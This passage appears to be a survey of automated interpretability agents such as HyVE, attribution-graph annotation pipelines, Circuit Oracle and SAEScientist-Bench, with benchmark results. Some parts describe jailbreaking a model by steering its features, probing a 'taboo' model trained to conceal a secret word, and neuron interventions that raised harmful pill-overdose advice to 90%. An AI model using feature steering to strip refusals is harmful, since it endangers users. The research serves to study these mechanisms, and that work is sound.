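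The programs themselves are less protected. Weiss and colleagues published the running-fraction function in 2021 as one step in a program that checks brackets, and Lindner and colleagues used it as their main example. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the other programs in InterpBench, so they are the kind a language model would think of.

HyVE is also given examples of the task's inputs and outputs. A backbone that recognises a running fraction can infer that one component has to detect "x" and another has to take an average. If the circuit is one MLP layer followed by one attention head, there is only one sensible way to assign the two jobs. Although the benchmark makes it difficult to remember an answer, a backbone may still be able to work one out without experiments.

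### 84 circuits and five tags

Khan and colleagues labeled the components of 84 circuits by tracing each one back to the line of RASP it implements. Every component has a short description and one of five tags. The benchmark's dataset card on Hugging Face gives these counts:

| Tag | Type of component | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPER | MLP layer | Transforms each position separately into a new value | 72 |
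| COMBINER | MLP layer | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| INDICATOR | MLP layer | Detects a property of the current token and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| AGGREGATOR | Attention head | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | 32 |
| ROUTER | Attention head | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

There are 163 components in total, or about two per circuit. The smallest circuits have one component and the largest has ten.

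Always answering MAPPER would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. Answering MAPPER for every MLP layer and AGGREGATOR for every attention head would be right for 72 + 32 = 104 components, or 64%, without running any experiments.

Khan and colleagues score the agent's answers in three ways. *Tag accuracy* is the share of components that the agent tags correctly. *Description quality* runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a partly correct description. *Task accuracy* is the share of circuits for which the agent correctly says what the whole model does. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judge the descriptions and task answers, and the lower of their two marks counts. Their marks agreed well with those of two human annotators, with a kappa of 0.75 for descriptions and 0.86 for tasks (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

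### HyVE explains the running fraction

HyVE takes one component at a time through these steps:

1. It plans what to observe, then writes and runs code that records the component's activations. It may not intervene on the model yet.
2. It proposes a hypothesis that the observations support and an experiment could disprove.
3. It writes a test plan, which has to include a causal intervention and state the result the hypothesis predicts.
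4. It writes code for the test, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result counts as a refutation.
5. After a refutation, it returns to step 2 with a note on what the test ruled out.

HyVE can try up to three hypotheses per component and make up to five attempts to run code in each stage. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. After the last component, it assigns the tags, writes the descriptions and summarises the whole task.

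Each piece of HyVE's code runs in a fresh process, so nothing stays in memory between attempts, unlike in the live notebook that Goodfire recommends. But HyVE can read a folder of ready-made functions for common interventions and call them in its code.

In the printed example, the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and investigates the MLP layer that detects "x". Claude compared the layer's outputs for different tokens and found that the output for "x" differed from those for other letters by about 2.65, while the outputs for any two other letters differed by only 0.04 to 0.07. It proposed that the layer writes a signal for whether the current token is "x".

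To test this, Claude patched the layer's output for "c" into a position containing "x", and then did the reverse. If the layer only signals "x" or "not x", each swap should change the answer as if the token itself had changed. The swaps produced 97% and 99% of that change. Claude marked the hypothesis as supported, chose the tag INDICATOR, and later correctly described the task as the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

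The attention head was harder to explain. One agent correctly wrote that the head collects the "x" signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but it also wrote that the head attends more to the "x" positions, which contradicts the reference answer. For "x a c x", equal weights on the four positions give the correct fraction, 1/2, but giving each "x" twice the weight of the other letters would produce 2/3.

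The agent's test could not have caught this. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage depended on the running fraction. This would show that the head matters, but the result would look much the same for either attention pattern. Looking at the head's attention weights would test the pattern directly. It would also help check the reference answer, which comes from the RASP program, because the retraining matched only the head's output.

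### Good plans and working code

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four backbones and rated the agent's reasoning for 17 components from ten of the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 2, one author scored whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and two annotators scored whether each test plan tested the hypothesis. The lower of the two annotators' scores counted.

| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Hypotheses (0–2) | Test plans (0–2) | Code runs that worked |
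|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Guessing from component type | 64% | – | – | – | – | – |

The tags distinguish the backbones poorly. Qwen's accuracy was three points above the guessing rule's, and the best backbone's was 15 points above it. Descriptions and tasks distinguish the backbones better, and Qwen was far behind on both.

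For each of the three stronger backbones, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations, so proposing a hypothesis was not their main difficulty. Qwen often started from a valid but general observation and added unsupported details.

Testing hypotheses was harder. In a circuit that spots spam keywords, an agent proposed that an MLP layer detects spam patterns by combining features from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the layer's output at spam words and ablate one neuron, which could show that the layer matters for spam but not whether it uses earlier tokens. In another circuit, an agent proposed that a layer transforms each token, then planned to ablate the three strongest neurons, which would not test that idea.

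GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans often tested the hypothesis only indirectly. Gemini came second on both plans and code, and scored best on descriptions and tasks. The plan ratings are the least certain numbers in the table because the two annotators agreed on them only moderately. But GPT-5.4 also had a clear lead when language models rated the plans for the whole benchmark.

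Most failures were ordinary programming errors. Agents mixed up array dimensions, called the ready-made functions or TransformerLens incorrectly, or forgot to store their output under the required name. They also miscounted positions by overlooking the start marker at the beginning of every sequence. In the input "x a c x", the first "x" is at position 1, so code that patches position 0 changes the marker instead. Such code may run without crashing and return a result for the wrong token, and that run would still appear as a success in the last column of the table.

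GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did, and Khan and colleagues attribute this to its code. If 48% of runs fail and failures are independent, all five attempts would fail only 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5% of the time, so the retries should have helped more than they did. It seems likely that GPT-5.4 kept failing on the same experiments. Khan and colleagues suggest simpler functions for common interventions, which would probably help more than raising the number of attempts.

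Claude was also the most expensive backbone, at $1.76 per circuit, against $0.92 for GPT-5.4 and $0.40 for Gemini. Circuits had two components on average, so Claude cost about $0.90 per component, which is within the range of what Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost per feature.

### How much the tests add

To measure the value of each stage, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE without observations and then without validation. Without validation, the agent's first hypothesis goes straight to the final description. Each cell shows the scores for the full system, the version without observations, and the version without validation, in that order.

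| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% / 66% / 70% | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.45 | 63% / 59% / 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% / 72% / 73% | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 75% / 57% / 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% / 73% / 69% | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 83% / 73% / 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% / 65% / 68% | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 25% / 23% / 24% |

The full system had the best task accuracy with every backbone, but for two of the four, skipping the causal tests made little difference. GPT-5.4 lost three points of task accuracy, or two or three circuits out of 84, and Qwen's scores moved by one point in either direction. When Khan and colleagues ran the full system three times on 31 of the circuits, GPT-5.4's task accuracy had a standard deviation of four points, which is larger than the loss from skipping the tests.

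Claude and Gemini, the two backbones whose code usually ran, lost more, including 10 and 14 points of task accuracy. This makes sense, because a test that crashes can't correct a wrong hypothesis. Validation may help more than the GPT-5.4 results suggest, and GPT-5.4 may rarely have benefited from it.

Khan and colleagues would require validation even if it made no difference to the scores. They don't accept a first hypothesis as an explanation of the mechanism until a causal test has supported it, even if it leads to a correct description. A lucky guess and a tested finding get the same score when they use the same words. On a real model, where there is no answer key, the causal test is the main way to tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to HyVE's tentative explanations. Khan and colleagues also recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to the person reviewing the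 results.

### Claude Code without the workflow

HyVE determines when its backbone model observes, guesses and tests. To see whether this structure matters, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits, with 55 components, to Claude Code, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code received the same information about each circuit but had no set procedure to follow.

HyVE and Claude Code both had 77% task accuracy. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, and 94% of its code runs worked, compared with 69% of Claude Code's.

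The larger difference was in the evidence. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observations alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

Task accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has investigated anything. HyVE's instructions add to the problem because they require an agent summarising a circuit to trust the examples over the mechanism if the two conflict. This is sensible for getting the task right, but it means the agent's summary can be correct even if its account of the components is wrong.

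The comparison also changes several things at once. HyVE's instructions require every test to include an intervention, but Claude Code's did not, so the result shows only what Claude Code does by default. Asking Claude Code for causal evidence would show how much of HyVE's advantage comes from its separate stages.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how the model completes sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" in a single step. They removed as much of the computation as they could without losing the answer. Ziyu Yao co-wrote both papers.

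In the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same position. For the token "20", this average keeps the number and the fact that the prompt is an addition, but loses the other two numbers. Accuracy held up when they did this in layers 0 to 14 but collapsed when they extended it to layer 15. They then allowed only the last token to read from the others, and found that it needed to do so only in layers 15 and 16, after which it could finish the sum alone. This reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

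Khan and colleagues chose ten components of this circuit for HyVE to explain. They worked out the reference roles themselves, with interventions on 99 sums that Llama-3-8B always answers correctly. The table uses the earlier notation, in which 16.21 means head 21 in layer 16.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy with the component switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries the first number to the last token | 19% |
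| Head 15.13 | Carries the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | 100% |
| MLP layer 20 | Builds features that the sum needs | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| MLP layer 31 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 99% |
| Head 26.3 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 100% |
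| Head 28.18 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 100% |

Khan and colleagues included the last four on purpose. Each looks important because it promotes the right answer under the logit lens, but the model does just as well without it. Mamidanna and colleagues had already noticed that heads 26.3 and 28.18 point to the answer while attending mostly to the start marker.

The backup heads can mislead in a different way, because they matter only when other heads are missing. With head 15.3 removed, accuracy is 75%. Also removing 15.31 lowers it to 41%, and then removing 16.1 lowers it to 12%.

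Claude handled both kinds of head well in the runs that Khan and colleagues describe. It hypothesized that head 15.13 carries the second number, and predicted that ablating the head would make the model's answers cluster near the sum of the first and third numbers (57 instead of 77 for "42 + 20 + 15 ="). The test supported this hypothesis. Claude first guessed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of the third number, but ablating it had no effect. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, ablated it together with 15.3 and 15.31, and found the further drop.

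Three people rated each backbone's descriptions of the ten components, and the majority verdict counted:

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude is unlikely to have got its result from memory, because the paper on this circuit appeared after the backbones' reported training cutoff and did not give a role for each of the ten components. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be luck, since this is only one circuit with ten components, but Gemini is too far behind for luck to explain the difference.

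According to Khan and colleagues, Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. If a component promoted the right answer under the logit lens, or attended to a particular position, Gemini tended to describe that as the component's function. Even if Gemini misdescribed all four redundant components, it also misdescribed at least three that do affect the answer, directly or as backups.

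Gemini had the best descriptions and task accuracy on the benchmark, so the benchmark did not predict this failure. One reason may be that every component HyVE has to explain in the benchmark belongs to the circuit by construction, so an agent never has to conclude that one is unnecessary. HyVE's standard instructions also say that all the listed components are causally relevant to the task. If Khan and colleagues kept that sentence for Llama-3-8B, it was misleading for four of the ten components, and an agent that believed it would have had a reason to find a function for each of them.

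## Mid-2026: agents that read attribution graphs

HyVE needs a list of parts before it can start. An attribution graph provides this kind of list for almost any prompt, along with the links between the parts, but someone still has to work out what each part does. In 2026, several groups tried to have language models do this. Most of their systems are fixed pipelines that run the same steps on every graph, but one, Circuit Oracle, is an agent that decides where in the graph to look next.

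### How an attribution graph is computed

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method at Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. Transcoders take the place of the target model's MLP layers. The Anthropic team used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. On its own, the result is a rough copy. The largest one for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts.
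2. For the prompt under study, the program adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong, as *error nodes*. It also fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on this prompt. The copy's output now matches the original exactly.
3. The program computes how much each node contributed to each later one. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens.
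4. A pruning step removes the nodes and links with little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention patterns in step 2 makes the contributions add up. The link, or edge, from a source s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight measures how strongly the direction that s writes lines up with the direction that t reads, summed over every route between them.

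Take an invented example with two-number activations and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8). A "Texas" feature in a later layer reads along (0.5, 1). The weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the edge is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. Suppose "Texas" has three other inputs:

| Source | Edge into "Texas" |
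|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4.4 |
| The token "Dallas" itself | 0.9 |
| "Sports team" feature | −0.5 |
| Error node | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.0 |

The total is the "Texas" feature's value before the threshold is applied. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active at 6.0. A fifth of that comes from an error node, which has no inputs, so nobody can trace that part further back.

The "Texas" feature has to reach the last token, "is", through an attention head to affect the answer. Suppose a head at "is" puts half its attention on "Dallas", and that full attention would add 0.8 to a "say Austin" feature for each unit of "Texas". With "Texas" active at 6.0, the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 6.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4.

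These numbers are exact for the copy. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that a single backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node. But about a hundred features are active at each token, and the full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

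### What the graph leaves out

The graph includes the information that an attention head moves, but not why the head attended where it did. In the example, the 0.5 is taken as given. If "Texas" or "capital" had caused the head to attend to "Dallas", the graph would have no edge for that influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this affected one of their own cases, in which the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they think its main role is to steer attention.

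Graphs that cover attention became available to anyone in April 2026. The research group OpenMOSS had trained sparse features for both attention and MLP layers, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention feature is a separate node. Selecting one lists the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. Each pair has one feature at the position the head reads from and one at the position it writes to. For the invented head, the list might pair "Texas" at "Dallas" with "capital" at "is".

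The copy can still reach an answer differently from the original model. However, when Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the original, the results mostly matched their graphs. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of several prompts into one account of a task.

### Why one graph takes hours

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs for open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Two weeks later, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

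A graph takes seconds to generate but much longer to read. A researcher usually starts at the output, clicks on a node, reads the passages that activate it, names it and moves on to its strongest inputs. The researcher also groups nodes that seem to do the same job into a *supernode*. Anthropic's researchers estimate that this takes one to two hours per graph, so reading those first 5,000 graphs would have taken 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

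Neuronpedia's automatic labels help with single nodes. Lin describes a new labeling method for the graphs that also gives the labeling model the tokens that come right after a feature's strongest activations. The old method had labeled one feature "citation numbers", but the next token was always "8", so the new label is "say 8". These are still one-shot labels, and grouping the nodes was still manual. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (June 2026) used a graph to explain how a model slid from refusing to producing repetitive nonsense over a 14-turn conversation. The researchers picked out the chain of features and grouped them by hand.

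Hanna and colleagues give an example of a finished interpretation of an attribution graph, for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. They found a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a similar "California" group in a prompt about Oakland. To test the groups, they multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. Steering this strong gives weaker evidence about what the features do at their ordinary strength.

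### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping in about the simplest way possible. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five activating passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes.
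2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, or leaves them ungrouped.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

This is a fixed pipeline. GPT-5 mini chooses the groups, but it doesn't decide which evidence to look at next or run experiments. It also doesn't receive the graph's edges or each feature's layer and token position. A graph pruned to 40–80 features costs about $0.05 to process, and one with about 585 features costs $0.60.

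The main test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a supernode for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of the graphs. Two of the other three contained suitable features that the pipeline had missed, and one had none.

Two results are evidence that GPT-5 mini's groups reflect the graph, and not just the prompt and what the model already knows, such as that Dallas is in Texas. First, when Patel and colleagues ran the same pipeline on MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, it produced no "Vermont" group for a prompt about Burlington, though GPT-5 mini surely knows where Burlington is. Second, switching off a middle-step group lowered the target model's probability of giving the right answer, and doubling the group raised it. Doubling is a much smaller change than the factor of ten that Hanna and colleagues used.

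Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 published graphs. In *feature detection*, a language model reads a supernode's description and has to pick which one of ten features belongs to it. In *text detection*, it has to pick which five of ten passages activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
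|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 49 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

People and the pipeline tied on text detection. The pipeline's lead on feature detection is hard to interpret because the nine wrong options come from the features that the grouping left out. A pipeline that groups nearly everything relevant leaves mostly punctuation and grammar features as wrong options, which are easy to rule out, while a person who pins only the clearest features leaves near-duplicates of them, which are harder to rule out. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same ordering on feature detection.

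A test on arithmetic shows that supernodes can score well while explaining almost nothing about how a model adds. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a model adds numbers along two routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 additions, and a language model classified the names of the 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 names, about 1%, described a mechanism. Most referred to a digit or symbol in the prompt, and 29% referred to a number to output. Yet on 20 of these graphs the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection, so the groups were coherent.

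Because annotation is cheap, researchers can also search graphs without a specific question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at the lower price. GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria, such as whether it showed a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two interesting.

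In one graph, the target model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text never mentions water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning ahead. It could also be plain association, because a thing that highways follow and whose name starts with "North" is often a river. A first test would be to switch off the river features and check whether the model still writes "Fork". In the other graph, about an Academy Award, separate groups for several award categories were active at once. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so it is unknown how many interesting ones the filter missed.

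### Grouping neurons by what they do

Labels based on activating passages can miss a feature's role, because that role may depend on tokens far from the one where the feature activates. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight preceding tokens largely accounted for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

ADAG, another fixed pipeline, therefore gives each neuron two profiles on each prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token. The program groups neurons with similar profiles, using the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. Neurons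 that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore go into separate groups. Language models then describe each group, and a simulator scores the descriptions. People still choose the number of groups.

On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779), and the automatic descriptions of outputs scored better (0.812 and 0.648). The comparison is biased towards the language model because its score is for the best of 20 attempts, picked by the same simulator that produced the scores.

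The interventions are better evidence. Switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues then studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of samples. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, although about a fifth of those answers were incoherent. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

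### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by running new text through the target model. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five *probes*, short sentences with similar grammar and different content. For the Dallas prompt, one is "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records where each feature activates most strongly in each probe, and fixed rules turn the pattern into a role:

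| Role | Pattern across the probes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | That word, such as "Texas" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", from layer 7 on | The content word nearby, such as "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Spreads its activation over the sentence | "(containing) related" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | The word with the strongest activation |

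One feature in layer 20 shows why a single prompt isn't enough to identify what a feature does. On the Dallas prompt it peaked on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each soon followed by "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo swapped one entity for another in Gemma 2 2B. For a prompt about a city in Indiana, they suppressed the features labeled for Indiana and amplified those from a Minnesota graph. A swap succeeded if the model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. One control used random features from the same layers, and another used the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels.

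| Prompt asks for | Swaps | Labeled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of a place's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| The author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| The founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| A painter's first name | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls matter because suppressing an answer is easy. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new answer.

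The success rates are also generous because a pair counted as a success if any version of the swap worked. A swap could use the features for the input, the middle step, the answer or any combination of these, and the program searched for a strength that worked. The controls got a search too, so the gap between the columns is real, but a researcher who had to choose one intervention in advance would succeed less often. Some of the successes are weak evidence of reasoning, since amplifying a "Say (Saint)" feature should make the model write "Saint" whether or not it ever represented Minnesota.

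Only the Dallas graph had human labels to compare with, so Birardi and Paulo used it as the target for swaps from the 49 other states. Their automatic labels moved the answer to Austin for 40 states and the human labels did so for 38, which is about the same, although the human version used only 21 features in five groups and the automatic one used 458 in eight. The larger set explains more of the graph, with 53% of the influence from input to output flowing through it, compared with 30% for the human set.

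Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs and didn't test how sensitive the results are to them. The list of function words is English, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to French. The probes are also fixed before the pipeline has measured anything, so it can't follow up on an odd result. As future work, they suggest an agent that would use each probe's result to choose where to intervene next, within a limited number of actions.

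### Circuit Oracle

Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Oracle*, built a system that chooses its own next step. A user asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. Several agents answer it by using tool calls to move through the attribution graph over several hops. The agents need no special training. Each kind of task has a "skill", a set of written instructions and tools for that task, such as steering a transcoder feature.

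The invented Dallas graph shows how an agent might choose a path. Suppose the agent is investigating whether the model worked out the state before it answered. It could start at "Austin", find "say Austin" among its strongest inputs, and see the edge of 2.4 from "Texas". One hop further back, it would find 4.4 from "Dallas" and 1.2 from an error node. It could stop there and answer yes, or first switch off "Texas" to check. If most of the input had come from the error node, the graph could not settle the question and the agent would have to run an experiment. Patel and colleagues' pipeline would treat the "Texas" group the same way in either case.

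Tan, Kabir and colleagues tested the system on three tasks related to AI safety:

- Finding spurious features in the circuit behind a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A probe meant to recognise someone's profession might, for example, rely on gendered pronouns.
- Uncovering what a "taboo" model conceals. Such a model has been through extra training to keep a particular word secret.
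- Jailbreaking a model, or getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse, by intervening on its features.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat methods that were designed for that one task and don't use the attribution graph. This is a demanding comparison for a general system, and the tasks have outcomes that someone can check, unlike the quality of a supernode's name. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the graph, because Circuit Oracle also has agents and steering tools that those methods lack. Giving the same agents a graph with shuffled edges would show how much they rely on it. Haklay and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling their agents' evidence.

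A correct answer can also come from a poor reading of the graph. A successful jailbreak shows that the chosen features affect refusal, but an agent with a steering tool could find them by trial and error. Separately, comparing the agent with a fixed pipeline on the same questions could test whether choosing its own steps helps. Haklay and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their agent and a one-shot system.

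## September 2026: ten agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features

Circuit Oracle starts from the features in one prompt's graph. An agent given only a concept, such as "Portuguese", has to search a whole dictionary for the matching feature, as FeatureFinder did in May 2026. In September, Tan and colleagues released SAEScientist-Bench, which compares agents on this search.

The target model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions. The benchmark uses Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 9 and 20, each with 131,072 features. Each of its 20 tasks pairs a concept with one of the two layers. Six tasks concern languages, and the rest cover topics such as cats, gardening advice, tax filing, job postings and symptom reports.

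The agent receives a description of the concept and has the single command described earlier, which finds active features or measures ones the agent specifies. It writes texts, compares candidates and submits the number of one feature. It has no internet access and decides when to stop, with a limit of one hour.

The evaluator then tests the submitted feature on 20 texts that the agent has not seen. For Portuguese, these are eight Portuguese sentences, eight near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese, and four unrelated English sentences. The evaluator also steers Gemma with the feature on 20 everyday instructions. Ten models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ran in Codex, and the others ran in Cursor, another coding tool.

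### The "Expert" is a set of features

Tan and colleagues compare the agents with a baseline they call "Expert", which scores 85.56. It is a set of 20 features, one per task, that the researchers chose in advance. No person did the same search as the agents. The cat feature, for example, comes from a steering preset on Neuronpedia. Where no preset existed, the researchers retrieved candidates with six texts that expressed the concept and six that did not, then checked them on 20 further texts.

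The benchmark later uses those 20 texts for scoring. The researchers kept the reference features because they were good at telling the concept's texts from the others on these same texts, which gives them an advantage in the scoring. A person given the agents' command and an hour might score higher or lower than 85.56.

### Three scores

The *Rank* score measures how prominent the feature is when the concept is present. For each of the eight texts that express the concept, the evaluator averages the feature's three highest token activations and ranks the result against every other feature in the dictionary. If r is the submitted feature's average rank and r_ref is the reference feature's:

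Rank = 100 × 2 r_ref / (r + r_ref)

Suppose the reference has an average rank of 10. A submitted feature that also averages 10 scores 100, one that averages 30 scores 100 × 20/40 = 50, and one that averages 5 scores 133. A feature that is inactive on a text gets the worst possible rank, 131,072. If a feature ranks 10th on seven texts and is inactive on the eighth, its average rank is about 16,400, and being inactive on that one text lowers its score from 100 to 0.1.

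The *Activation* score measures selectivity, or how well the feature separates the eight texts with the concept from the twelve controls. It uses the AUROC, which is the share of text-control pairs in which the feature is more active on the text with the concept. Ties count as half.

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Suppose a feature's activations are 6 and 3 on two Portuguese sentences, and 4 and 0 on two controls. The Portuguese sentence has the higher activation in three of the four Portuguese-control pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and the score is 50. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a score of 0.

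Averaging three tokens keeps a single token from deciding the result. One Portuguese feature reached 5.56 on one token of an English sentence that lists Portuguese words, but only 2.96 on a Portuguese sentence. With the three-token average, the English sentence scores 1.85 and the Portuguese sentence scores 2.60.

For the *Steering* score, Gemma answers each instruction normally, with the feature's direction added, and with a random direction of the same length added. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. T is the average rating in each condition:

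Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_normal, T_random)) / 4)

With ratings of 3 for the feature, 0.2 for the normal answers and 0.6 for the random direction, the score is 100 × 2.4/4 = 60.

The overall score is the plain average of the three scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, for example, had an average rank of 642.6, compared with 13 for the reference feature, along with perfect separation and a steering rating of 3.55. These gave scores of 3.97, 100 and 88.75, which average 64.24. The reference feature scored 100, 100 and 85, which average 95.

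### Near the reference on selectivity, far behind on steering

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features ("Expert") | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
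| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
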